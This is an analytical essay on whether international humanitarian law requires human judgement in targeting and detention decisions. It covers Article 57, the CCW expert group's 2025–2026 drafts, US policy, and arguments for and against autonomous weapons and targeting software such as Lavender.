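The main provision on attacks is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I. Most of its precautions apply to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who must also "refrain from deciding" to launch a disproportionate one. The ICRC interprets this as requiring people to make the judgements themselves. In a 2019 paper, it wrote that the rules require "context-specific judgements" from those who plan, decide upon and carry out attacks. On this reading, armies must design and use AI systems, including decision-support systems, so that combatants can still make those judgements.

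The ICRC is right that the legal duty falls on people, since a drone cannot breach a treaty or be put on trial. But people can use machines to help meet their duties. A shipowner who must keep a vessel afloat may rely on an automatic pump, and is responsible if it fails. Commanders likewise rely on satellites to verify targets. Article 57 identifies who is responsible for an attack, but it doesn't specify which parts of the analysis they must do themselves.

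Other parts of the article don't specify who must act. Under Article 57(2)(b), for example, an attack that turns out to be unlawful "shall be cancelled or suspended". A drone that detected a child and broke off its attack would satisfy that wording. States outside the Protocol are bound only by customary law, where even the phrase "those who" is absent. The ICRC's own 2005 study of customary law places the duty to verify targets on "each party to the conflict", meaning the state or armed group as a whole.

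In *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020), the American law professor Eric Talbot Jensen argues against a requirement that a human decide. He says Article 57 prescribes an analysis, which a machine may one day carry out as well as people do, or better. He would hold weapons to the "best application possible" of the law, rather than the best that humans could manage.

The diplomats who negotiated the Protocol argued about which ranks the phrase "plan or decide" should cover. The Swiss delegation thought the phrase could burden junior soldiers with a responsibility that belonged to their superiors, and Jensen lists Afghanistan, Austria, the Netherlands and Sweden as having similar concerns. A large majority still wanted one provision for every situation, including close combat, where a junior officer may have to decide. The delegates all seem to have assumed that soldiers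 would make these decisions. That assumption is weaker than a rule requiring a human to decide, but it is hardly permission for a machine to do so, since delegates who never imagined a machine making the choice cannot have approved of it.

The Japanese legal scholar Masahiro Kurosaki, whom Jensen quotes, calls the human-centred approach "merely a product of the history" of the law. One objection is that the "reasonable commander" standard is about a person's judgement. Kurosaki answers that the standard is not intrinsically tied to commanders and "could be subject to adaptation" for autonomous weapons. His answer is partly a proposal for developing the law, because a standard that still has to be adapted does not yet fit machines.

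### What the disagreement among states proves

Jensen also relies on the lack of agreement among governments. Greece and Germany told the UN talks on autonomous weapons in 2019 that the law requires a degree of human control. That year Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's top lawyer, said there was nothing "intrinsically valuable" about operating a weapon manually. In his view, human control can be a useful way to comply with the law but should not be an end in itself.

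Britain took a third position, arguing that many safeguards, from design to use, together establish human control, and that direct human involvement in every detailed action of a system may be neither practical nor desirable. A British commander could therefore accept that the law requires human control and still let a weapon choose when to fire.

Such disagreement shows that states had not generally accepted a duty to have a person approve each strike, but it doesn't show that they had agreed there was no such duty. A government that rejects one description of human control may still think a person has to weigh the expected deaths.

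Jensen's conditions matter at least as much as the conclusion. Under them, a state may not field an autonomous weapon that cannot apply the required precautions. The state has to test this in a rigorous weapons review, with further reviews if the weapon keeps learning. Jensen accepts that choosing the least harmful of several targets "inherently requires judgment", and assumed in 2020 that machines had no judgment like that of humans.

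An army could therefore accept this reading and still be unable to use it. Before letting a drone decide whether three deaths are excessive, the army would have to show its reviewers that the drone decides such questions well. The tests of Arkin's governor and of the WARBENCH models would not be enough.

### When the launch is the decision

Another argument is that a human must decide, but that the commander who launches the weapon has already done so. On this view, the weapon doesn't need to make a legal judgement. Wood's argument about the headquarters is an example, because the commander had already chosen the building.

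Jensen supports this view with an example from the researcher Merel Ekelhof. A fighter pilot flies to a target that a targeting cell, including a lawyer, has already reviewed. Bad weather hides the target, so the pilot relies on the briefing, the aircraft's computer and the weapon's guidance system. The pilot never gathers intelligence or analyses the law, yet such attacks are routine. Ekelhof concludes that military control is spread across many people, and that looking only at the last of them is misleading.

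The example shows that the law does not require the person who fires the weapon to carry out the legal review. It doesn't show that an army can skip the review, because in Ekelhof's story people examined that particular target before the pilot took off.

Suppose instead that a commander launches an armed drone at eight in the evening to search a district for six hours and destroy up to three drone workshops in garages. Half the garages have a flat above them, where four people sleep on average, and the missile would kill them all. The commander should expect 3 × 0.5 × 4 = 6 civilian deaths if it destroys all three, and decides that this would not be excessive. At one in the morning the drone finds a workshop below a flat where twelve wedding guests are staying and fires, although the commander would have refused that strike if an officer had proposed it by itself.

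Whether the commander complied depends partly on what counts as "the attack". If the attack was the whole mission, the commander weighed six expected deaths against three workshops. If each strike was a separate attack, nobody weighed this strike. Article 49 of the Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence", which could describe either the mission or a single strike.

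Treating the mission as one attack does not remove the duty to cancel. Jensen cites the researchers Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who observed that people have used weapons they cannot recall ever since someone first threw a rock in anger. But a rock lands within seconds, which leaves little time for anything to change, while a family can come home during a six-hour mission. Jensen accepts that an autonomous weapon must be able to cancel an attack, using evidence from outside or from its own sensors. If the drone's camera could show the guests but its software could not recognise them, the commander would have trouble arguing that the army had taken every feasible precaution.

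When the mission is smaller, the launch decision covers more of what happens. If the commander sends the drone to one street for twenty minutes, after analysts have watched the buildings, the decision resembles the one Ekelhof's targeting cell made. Putting a person at the trigger is not enough. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, also quoted by Jensen, argue that someone who presses "fire" because a computer indicates they should, without understanding why, does not really exercise control.

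The texts therefore support a requirement that, until machines can make these judgements well, a person must judge each attack while they can still foresee its effects. This demands more than a signature on a launch order, but less than the ICRC's critics fear. Article 57 does not require the person to watch the strike live or fire the weapon. If engineers built a machine that could do the whole analysis reliably, the wording of Article 57 alone would probably not forbid an army from using it.

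Critics also argue that autonomous weapons leave nobody to punish. Jensen replies that responsibility falls on everybody who plans or decides, including senior commanders and the people who develop and approve the weapon. This explains who owes the duty but is less convincing about punishment, because most crimes require intent, and the commander in the example did not intend to kill twelve guests. The law professor Laura Dickinson suggests that armies could use administrative inquiries, sanctions and reforms where criminal law does not apply.

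### A tribunal, a court or a board

The detention rules are more specific about who decides. A "competent tribunal" resolves doubts about prisoner-of-war status (Article 5 of the Third Geneva Convention). Civilians interned in a state's own territory can have their internment reconsidered by an "appropriate court or administrative board" (Article 43 of the Fourth Convention). Those interned in occupied territory can appeal, and a "competent body" later reviews their internment (Article 78).

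Kurosaki's point about history also applies to these words. The drafters of 1949 could not imagine a court without people, so one could say they assumed human judges without requiring them. But the argument is weaker here for three reasons.

The drafters of Article 5 of the Third Geneva Convention said they wanted people to decide a captive's status. According to the ICRC's 1960 commentary, an earlier draft left the decision to "some responsible authority". Delegates objected that a decision with such grave consequences should not be left to a single person, who might often be of low rank. They would probably not have been reassured by a tribunal with no human members.

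Another is what the court or board has to do. An army that interned a man because of a threat score would not be reconsidering the case if it ran the same model on the same data, because it would get the same number. A different model might disagree, but the man would still need a way to challenge the facts. Nor could software that the detaining army has trained on its own records easily be the independent and impartial body that the ICRC's guidelines ask for. (A board of the army's own officers is open to a similar objection.)

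Third, the wording of Article 43 leaves less room for an excuse than that of Article 57. Article 57 requires attackers to do what is feasible, and in fast combat it may not be feasible to have a lawyer study each target. Article 43 allows some flexibility about when the first review takes place, but the internee is still entitled to one. An army usually has the means to do this work. With the looser of the two cut-offs considered earlier, the army kept 400 people in detention. A three-member board that spent an hour on each person twice a year would need 2,400 working hours a year, little more than one full-time post, excluding the time spent gathering evidence.

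The case for requiring a human is therefore stronger in detention than in targeting, but it covers only part of detention and is strongest for reviews and appeals. Article 42 allows a state to order internment but does not specify who must give the order, and Article 78 leaves the first decision to a "regular procedure" set by the occupying power. An army could argue that software may make the first decision as long as a board reviews it soon afterwards. Since the law now requires an assessment of each individual, that argument would succeed only if the software could assess individuals.

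Ordinary prisoners of war get no review of whether they are dangerous, so the question of whether a human must decide hardly arises for them. In conflicts with armed groups, IHL treaties provide no tribunal or board for internment, so human rights law is the better source of a review requirement. Article 9 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights entitles anyone detained to have a court decide whether the detention is lawful, though states disagree about how far the Covenant applies to their forces abroad.

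Requiring a board also doesn't guarantee careful review, since three officers who confirmed every high score after a minute's reading would still be a board. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin court tried to address this problem by requiring judges to give reasons for a sentence that were independent of the risk score. The Geneva Conventions contain no similar rule.

### What states drafted in Geneva

Governments have spent more than a decade discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026 they met as a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), chaired by Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands. They were to agree on "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", meaning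 passages that might later go into a treaty or something weaker.

The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) came close to the ICRC's position. It stated that IHL imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". It also said that complying with international law required "context-appropriate human judgement and control". States should provide this partly through a responsible chain of command, which included "ensuring assessment of legal obligations by a human", particularly regarding the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets.

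Other measures in the draft would have made that assessment easier. Under the draft, states should limit the types of target a weapon can engage, how long and where it operates, and the number of engagements. They should also prevent it from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, and make sure that someone could deactivate it in time or that it could disable itself.

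Even this wording would not have settled the dispute about the launch, because it left open when the human had to assess the obligations and whether each target needed a separate assessment. The commander who approved the six-hour mission at eight o'clock could claim to have complied. The measures were also things that states "should" do, and the GGE on LAWS noted that nothing in the draft had consensus until everything did.

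By July 2026, the text on the human role had moved to paragraph 36 of a new draft. Human Rights Watch (2026) and the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) both urged states to keep that paragraph, and the working paper warned against losing the detailed measures. It also asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence or that otherwise target people, and for a rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The limit matters because a civilian bus, for example, may carry soldiers when someone programs the weapon but only civilians when the weapon finds it.

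The ICRC described these additions as complementary to existing IHL. It believes that IHL already requires human judgement, but does not claim that IHL already bans every autonomous weapon aimed at people.

### What was cut

On 3 September, the day before the talks were due to end, the chair circulated another draft, which omitted a paragraph on making and transferring weapons that could not comply with IHL. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, the chair removed the paragraph because some delegations rejected the word "shall" as treaty language, and replacing it with "should" might have weakened obligations that states already had.

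Switzerland called the remaining text a minimum basis for moving forward. Brazil said that any further dilution would be untenable, but more cuts followed. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, relays an anonymously sourced report that American and Russian diplomats heavily revised the text in the last 15 hours and deleted the requirement that weapons operate in a "predictable and reliable" way. The group officially adopted its final report on 4 September, but the chair had proposed to "stop the clock", and the meeting finished in the early hours of the next day.

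Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. Together, the ICRC's paper, the chair's explanation and Human Rights Watch's account of the adopted report show what happened to several provisions.

| Subject | Earlier wording | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Human control and judgement | Needed to comply with international law (December) | Kept, but only for IHL |
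| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" (December) | Cut from the final report |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account when designing and developing weapons (December) | References cut from the final report |
| Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability | Required (July) | References cut from the final report |
| Making, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL | States "shall refrain", with exceptions for training and countermeasures (December) | Removed on 3 September |
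| Targets | States should restrict the weapons to military objects (December) | Gone by July |

Predictability matters most for the argument about the launch, because a commander can decide in advance about a six-hour mission only if the weapon will behave roughly as expected. The earlier drafts also prohibited weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as IHL requires, and Human Rights Watch confirms that the final report restricts systems that cannot comply with that law. A lawyer could derive a need for predictability from such a rule, but would have to argue for it.

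It is less clear whether the report kept the words about a human assessing the legal obligations. Human Rights Watch does not list them among the deletions, and states that the report affirms the need for human control and judgement. The headline of Yu's article mentions the loss of "human review safeguards", but the deletion the article describes concerns predictability. A week after the adoption, the chair told a preparatory meeting that the report still specified how people exercise control and judgement, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. This suggests some detail survived, though not necessarily the December phrase.

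A change in word order may also matter. The December draft used "human judgement and control", while in September both the chair and the Turkish delegate spoke of "control and human judgment". In the September wording, "human" no longer clearly describes the control, so a government could argue that software may supply the control if a person supplied some judgement earlier.

### One report, several readings

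EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems: Consensus Without Agreement?* (2026) reasonably questions whether the consensus reflects agreement. Hours before the text was adopted, the Turkish delegate said, according to a United Nations transcript, that the text's references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. Even where the text uses "must", Turkey accepts only its existing obligations, and it has not joined Additional Protocol I. It also denied that its agreement showed the wording to be customary law.

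Russia said the following week that human control is important for complying with IHL, but that states should decide on its "specific forms and methods". It also saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and thought autonomous weapons could reduce harm. Austria, which wants a treaty, complained in the same United Nations meeting that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. It warned that many national interpretations could undermine the law.

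These statements weaken the report as evidence for a requirement that a person approve each attack, but it still has some value. In 2020 Jensen wrote that the parties had never acknowledged a legal need for human involvement in selecting and engaging targets. They have since adopted wording that compliance with IHL needs control and human judgement, and even Russia calls human control important. They have not agreed on how much control is needed, at what stage, or over which decisions.

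The definition they agreed on may help with the question of stage. The chair explained that a weapon counts as autonomous because of what it can do, whatever its main purpose. It still counts if a human gives it a class of targets and it selects the objects to attack from that class. A "specific group of targets" is different, according to the United Nations transcript, because the people planning or carrying out the attack must have chosen the group themselves, for example a particular formation. A weapon sent to find "drone workshops" is therefore autonomous, while one sent against three garages that officers have already picked seems not to be.

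### The November mandate

On 21 November 2026 the parties responded to the report by giving the experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draw up an international instrument, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The parties will decide only afterwards whether to make it a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing IHL already governs autonomous weapons.

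The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the effort. The Swiss president of the conference defended the outcome as a significant step forward, but the ICRC regretted that the parties had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

Neither side's position settles what the law requires today. A state may want a treaty because it thinks the present law is inadequate, or because it thinks the law already requires human judgement and wants others to stop denying it. Opponents of a treaty may believe that IHL is sufficient because it already demands human control, as Russia does, or because it regulates results, as Ney argued. Until the new instrument exists and states accept it as binding, a lawyer has to start from Article 57 and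 customary law.

### American policy

The United States has had its own rule since 2012, before any of these drafts. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each target. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the United States said the appropriate level can differ between weapons, situations and even functions of the same weapon.

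The directive therefore leaves room to argue that the decision to launch is enough, because a commander who understands a weapon and limits its mission may already have exercised sufficient judgement. The directive's main safeguard is that senior officials must review many kinds of autonomous weapon before formal development and again before use. It exempts some defensive systems that a person supervises, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need.

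The department can change these internal rules without the agreement of Congress or other states. The rules are useful evidence of how American officials think armed forces can comply with IHL, but poor evidence that the law requires human judgement, because a government may adopt a policy for safety or public confidence without believing the law requires it.

### The systems on the officer's screen

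The Geneva drafts and the directive are about weapons. The December definition covers a system that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human operator". That excludes a program that recommends 100 targets a day to an officer who must approve each one. It also excludes a program that scores detainees, and the December draft has no rules on detention. The earlier IHL duties and the ICRC's statements about decision-support systems still apply to both programs.

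Suppose analysts watch one street for a day, a lawyer reviews the plan, and a commander launches an autonomous drone there for twenty minutes. The new texts apply to that mission but not to an officer who spends two minutes on each of 100 recommendations and approves nearly all of them, even though the people behind the drone may have exercised far more legal judgement. The December draft asked states to counter automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence points against it, but only for autonomous weapons. The officer probably needs that protection more, because the job consists entirely of deciding whether to approve a machine's advice.

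## If a machine followed the law better than soldiers, should a human still decide?

The wording of Article 57 would probably not forbid a weapon that could reliably carry out the whole legal analysis of an attack. If such a weapon followed IHL better than soldiers do, requiring a human decision would lead to more civilian deaths. Anyone who still wanted a human to decide would need a reason other than accuracy.

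### The case for the machine

Ronald Arkin, who designed the ethical governor, thinks armies could one day have a moral duty to use such weapons. Trabucco and Heller, in *Beyond the Ban* (2022), set out his six reasons. A robot has no instinct for self-preservation, so it can wait and find out more about a target even if the enemy destroys it in the meantime. Its sensors will one day outperform human eyes. It feels no hatred, fear or exhaustion. It does not ignore evidence that contradicts its expectations. It can combine information from more sources than a person can, and faster. A robot working alongside soldiers could also report their crimes. (The point about expectations looks weaker now than when Arkin made it in 2013, given how badly the language models in WARBENCH handled contradictory reports.)

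Trabucco and Heller add evidence of human error. In Afghanistan, American soldiers saw a group cutting grass with sickles in an area where the enemy had attacked before. The soldiers mistook the sickles for guns and, because nobody was wearing a headscarf, took the group for men. They were girls, who were using their headscarves to carry the grass. The soldiers killed one and injured four. The American research organisation CNA (2018) reports that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties for which US forces were responsible in Afghanistan.

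Psychologists can partly explain such mistakes. Noise, heat, lack of sleep and fear make people worse at combat tasks. Gunners who expect to meet the enemy tend to see an unknown vehicle as hostile. In one experiment, people holding a gun were more likely to think others were holding guns too.

Trabucco and Heller also conclude that if a state owned a machine that was better than its soldiers at sparing civilians, the duty to take precautions would require the state to use it.

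Several of these advantages don't depend on autonomy, though. Someone flying a drone from another continent doesn't have to fear being killed, and can wait as long as a robot can. An autonomous weapon should be compared with the best human-controlled alternative, which often isn't an exhausted infantryman.

### What comparison would prove it?

According to Trabucco and Heller, nobody has compared soldiers and machines systematically. They want researchers to identify the mental tasks that obeying each rule of IHL requires. The soldiers in Afghanistan, for example, had to recognise civilian clothes, notice that nobody wore a fighter's emblem, see that the girls were cutting grass and not digging trenches, and tell a sickle from a rifle. Researchers would then measure how well people and machines perform such tasks now and estimate how much each could improve. With those results, they could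 map the situations in which each does better.

The existing figures on soldiers do not provide an error rate. CNA's figure shows what went wrong in incidents that harmed civilians, not how often soldiers misidentify people. Trabucco and Heller also cite the 1991 Gulf War, in which friendly fire destroyed 27 of the 35 armoured vehicles that American forces lost. That share was high partly because all other causes, including the Iraqi army, destroyed only eight.

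The figures on machines are no better. *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2023) relies partly on a manufacturer's claim that its security scanner can identify weapons with almost 95 percent certainty. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (Schwarz and Renic, 2025) traces this figure to a promotional video for a product that looks for concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls. Another critic, the lawyer Marta Bo, objects that nobody can compare human and machine error without statistics on human error. In *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) accepts that experimenters cannot fully reproduce combat. But he thinks this limits the training of soldiers more than that of machines, because a machine can practise in far more situations and its trainers need not simulate the fear of death.

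A fair test would have to count attacks as well as errors. Suppose soldiers attack 100 targets and get five wrong, while a machine attacks 400 and gets eight wrong. The machine's error rate is 2 percent instead of 5, but it makes three more mistaken attacks. It also destroys about four times as many real targets, which might or might not shorten the war. *Crimes of Dispassion* revives an old worry that systematic killing without emotion leads to more violence, and the error rate alone is not enough to tell whether that has happened.

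Machines also repeat their errors. A tired soldier may mistake a sickle for a rifle once, but every drone running the same software could make that mistake until engineers find the fault. The engineers can then fix it in all the drones, which an army can't do with its soldiers.

For tasks at which machines fail, Trabucco and Heller suggest letting a weapon attack only unquestionably lawful targets. This restriction would probably have saved the girls, but it would prevent most attacks on people where the enemy wears no uniform. An army could also give its soldiers the same order. The machine's advantage over them is that nobody on its own side dies if it waits too long to attack.

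Heller's main claim is that an army may use an autonomous weapon only in situations where the weapon complies with IHL at least as well as soldiers do, and that the state has to show that it does. Heller thinks weapons could meet this standard soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in cities.

### A law that permits killing but does not demand it

In *Programmed to Obey* (2025), the law professors Shany and Shereshevsky accept for the sake of argument that a machine follows the law better than soldiers, but they still object to using it.

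They start from the fact that IHL permits attacks on lawful targets but never requires them. A soldier with an enemy in his sights may legally let him go, and some soldiers do. While fighting in the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell saw an enemy soldier run along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell had come to Spain to shoot "Fascists", but he did not shoot this man, who was "visibly a fellow-creature". The philosopher Michael Walzer later used the story to show that soldiers can recognise an enemy's humanity even when the law allows them to kill him.

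An autonomous weapon that attacked every lawful target would have fired. Shany and Shereshevsky fear that, over a whole war, such weapons would replace the selective use of force with constant use of all the force the law permits against every lawful target.

Shany and Shereshevsky then connect choice with dignity. They argue that soldiers who can refuse to shoot, for whatever reason, remain people rather than parts of a mechanism, and that their targets can hope because the outcome is not yet fixed. They conclude that a person should be able to intervene in each attack while it is happening, not just choose to launch the weapon, even if this does not reduce the harm.

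Shany and Shereshevsky do not treat this as an absolute rule. If autonomous weapons greatly reduced suffering, that could outweigh the loss of choice, but a state would have to make a strong case, for example in its legal review of the weapon. Suppose soldiers would kill 50 civilians by mistake in 1,000 attacks. If a machine would kill 48, Heller's test favours the machine, but they would probably keep the soldiers. If the machine would kill five, they might well agree with Heller. They do not say how large the improvement must be.

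### Could an army program restraint?

Whether a machine would use all the force the law allows depends on how engineers build it. Arkin's governor, for example, fires only if its orders require it to. Armies also often give soldiers orders stricter than the law, and could give a weapon the same ones. A rule against shooting unarmed soldiers who are running away might have spared the man Orwell chose not to shoot, and it would spare everyone like him without relying on an individual soldier's mercy.

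Shany and Shereshevsky concede that a weapon able to imitate human restraint would weaken their argument from the structure of the law, but they see few signs that states plan to build one. They also point out that its restraint would follow a script, so the effect on their argument about choice is less clear. A script has limits, since nobody would have thought beforehand of a rule to spare a soldier holding up his trousers, and an enemy who learned of such a rule could exploit it to protect every messenger.

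In their argument about choice, Shany and Shereshevsky value an open outcome even when a soldier spares someone on a whim. But engineers could make a weapon spare one lawful target in ten at random. The outcome would be open and the targets could hope, yet hardly anyone would think this had restored their dignity. Choice seems to matter because a person can see a reason to spare someone. The argument therefore depends on soldiers' compassion after all, and soldiers can also feel hatred.

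Heller argues that compassion cannot prevent mistakes, which cause most civilian deaths in combat, and that human soldiers also massacre civilians deliberately. Heller thinks soldiers are far more likely to carry out an illegal order than to disobey it, whereas engineers could perhaps build a weapon that would not attack anyone it recognised as a civilian. Mercy can also lead to deaths. At Anzio in the Second World War, British soldiers frightened off a German who was enjoying the spring weather instead of shooting him. Their sergeant said they should have killed him, because his friends would now learn where the British trenches were.

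Shany and Shereshevsky accept that cruelty is a problem for arguments from compassion, but say their own argument is about agency and does not assume that people behave better. This avoids the objection but seriously weakens their argument, since a soldier who murders a prisoner is also exercising agency. An army could allow mercy while limiting cruelty by letting a person refuse the machine's attacks but not order others. An angry officer could still decline to spare someone the machine had targeted, but could not add a victim. The army would lose some speed, and spared enemies would sometimes come back and kill.

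Distance is a harder problem, because the crew of a bomber at 25,000 feet cannot see anyone holding up his trousers, and Heller argues that most modern warfare is similarly remote. Shany and Shereshevsky answer that the formal ability to refuse is what counts, however much pressure the person is under. Courts likewise hold soldiers responsible for crimes they committed under heavy pressure. Shany and Shereshevsky's objection to autonomous weapons therefore does not carry over directly to decision-support systems, since an officer who usually defers to the software can still say no.

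This makes the requirement too easy to meet. Schwarz and Renic cite a system with which one person could approve 80 targets in an hour, or one every 45 seconds. If that person's formal power to refuse is enough, then it is also enough for someone to have 45 seconds to stop an autonomous drone. Orwell had the same power to refuse, but he also saw the man, while an officer looking at an address and a confidence score sees nothing that would prompt mercy.

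### Dignity and the imaginary soldier

An older argument is that being killed by a machine is an indignity in itself. The late Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, held that a machine cannot do justice to the gravity of taking a life, even if it is more accurate than a person. In his view, the machine treats its target as an object, and the target has no human to appeal to.

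Heller replies that critics compare the machine with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, thinks rationally, controls his anger and does what he intends. Most real soldiers in a firefight mainly want to survive. In Heller's view, the weapon decides nothing, because people choose the kinds of target it will attack. For example, since the 1960s navies have used a torpedo that seeks out any submarine within range. People under bombardment usually cannot tell whether a human or a machine fired. Some might prefer to be killed by a machine if it killed more quickly, or because a human killer could have shown pity and did not.

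Schwarz and Renic answer that the dignity argument does not require soldiers to be good. Even a bad soldier understands what it means to kill someone, and IHL was written for flawed people who have that understanding. They also reject the comparison with older weapons, because the systems that worry critics choose targets using a much broader set of features. Nobody knows exactly what such a system will do, so programming it is not the same as deciding to kill a particular person.

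Heller does show that the argument would condemn much existing warfare. Critics can accept that, and many already object to drone strikes on unidentified men whose behaviour looks suspicious. The torpedo is also a weak precedent for attacks on people, since it targets military vessels.

But Heller's second reply is harder to answer. If the machine would kill fewer civilians, banning it means that some people die so that a human can do the killing. Schwarz and Renic call the belief that machines will do better "an article of faith", and Heller asks whether they would change their minds if it came true. Critics who would are making an argument about accuracy, while those who would not have to explain to the additional victims' families why the manner of killing mattered more than the number of dead.

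### Who answers for a mistake?

Human Rights Watch has argued that autonomous weapons would leave gaps in criminal responsibility, because a court cannot punish a machine. Heller replies that people remain responsible if they use a weapon to commit a war crime or know that it will almost certainly commit one, and sometimes if they recklessly ignore the risk. For example, a weapon might confuse police uniforms with military ones and kill several policemen. The officer who launched it may not have known about the fault, but a programmer who did could be guilty of aiding the crime. Commanders also remain responsible if they fail to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates who operate the weapons.

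If nobody could have foreseen a machine's error, nobody can be punished for it. The same is true of some human mistakes. A soldier who attacks an ambulance because he honestly mistakes it for a tank has not committed a war crime, even if he was grossly careless. Heller therefore thinks critics must show that machines would make more of these unpunishable mistakes than soldiers do. A state can be responsible for a violation by its armed forces even when no individual is guilty of a crime.

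This answers the claim that criminal law suddenly stops working, but it is less of an answer to Schwarz (2026). In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, Schwarz thinks it is a mistake to begin by asking how to make weapons comply with the law. Schwarz would first ask whether what armed forces are doing now is leading to a more violent future, which no trial of an individual officer would address.

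### Twenty hours into a firefight

A case from Afghanistan tests several of these arguments. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the Khowst mountains in August 2009. They had been fighting for twenty hours and had taken casualties. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. Snipers reported seeing enemy movement through their scopes, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight.

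This example strongly supports Trabucco and Heller's argument. The soldiers were tired, under threat and expecting the enemy, and their elite training did not prevent the mistake. But a machine that received the same reports might have fired too, since they all supported the same conclusion. Ramos thinks AI that compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. That supports giving the platoon leader better information, which an army can do without letting the machine decide.

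Ramos still wants a human to decide in close ground combat, because a child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and it takes judgement to tell which. The mistake in Khowst does not itself support this conclusion, since human judgement failed there. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. Heller sets nearly the same limit on them, but expects it to change as machines improve.

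Shany and Shereshevsky want to preserve the power to hold fire. Ramos had that power, but it made no difference because nobody in the platoon had a reason to use it.

Having a human decide made the clearest difference to responsibility. Ramos told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his, although he had relied on what others saw. He could also explain which reports he had trusted and why, so that the next platoon leader might check such reports differently. An officer who had launched an autonomous weapon could also accept responsibility and explain why he trusted the weapon in general, but he would need its records and an engineer to explain why it fired there.

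### Mercy and explanation in detention

The performance argument is weaker for detention decisions. A model feels no desire for revenge, although it may be trained on records written by soldiers who did. But no test can fully show that it predicts better than a review board, because nobody finds out what the people who stayed in detention would have done if released.

The argument from choice carries over well, because IHL permits internment without requiring it. Under the Third Geneva Convention, a captor may release prisoners of war on parole, especially for the sake of their health. The Fourth encourages states to agree on releasing certain internees, such as children, mothers of infants, the sick and people they have held for a long time. A board might also send home a man it could lawfully keep, because his wife has died and nobody else can look after their children. A threat score would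 miss this reason unless someone had thought to include it. (Discretion is dangerous here too, since a board may be merciful only to men from a friendly tribe.)

Heller's point about distance mostly does not apply to detention. Unlike most targets of air strikes, a detainee can speak to the people deciding his case, and they can change their minds at the next review. Replacing them with software would therefore take away a real chance to appeal to somebody's humanity. Shany and Shereshevsky write about weapons, but they find more support for human control in human rights law than in IHL, and they note that human rights law matters more the further a situation is from the battlefield. That also makes their approach a better fit for detention.

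Accountability also works differently for targeting than for detention. An explanation of a mistaken strike can help investigators, the victim's family and perhaps the next commander, but it comes too late for the person who died. A detainee can use an explanation to contest his internment while he is still held.

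## Does human review catch the machine's mistakes?

Armed forces usually answer worries about targeting software by saying that a person makes the final decision. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, gave this answer about the 2026 strikes on Iran, according to the moderator of a Council on Foreign Relations panel. In the policy note for HCSS, Dorsey describes the assumption behind this answer, that errors in decision-support systems are non-critical because human oversight can correct them. Two recent wars and a few experiments provide some evidence on whether human oversight does correct these errors.

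### Twenty seconds per name

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published an article by Yuval Abraham about Lavender, the Israeli system that scored people in Gaza by their resemblance to known militants. Six Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The army had checked a sample of several hundred by hand, found that the system was right about 90 percent of the time, and then let officers use the list widely. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was male.

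An officer working at that speed would pass 180 names an hour, and if the error rate was right, about 18 of them would be wrong. According to the article, Lavender sometimes flagged policemen, relatives of militants and men who had the same name as a militant. Checking that a target was a man would not remove them.

The Israeli military denied this account. It said it did not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It also said that the system was only a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. Human Rights Watch (2026) has documented Israel's use of automated tools in Gaza, some of which use AI.

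Later reporting casts doubt on the 20-second figure. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a December 2024 Washington Post investigation and say the early reports that reviewers had only seconds were probably wrong. They think the army's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept. Also in December 2024, the New York Times reported that Israel had loosened its rules for bombing Hamas fighters.

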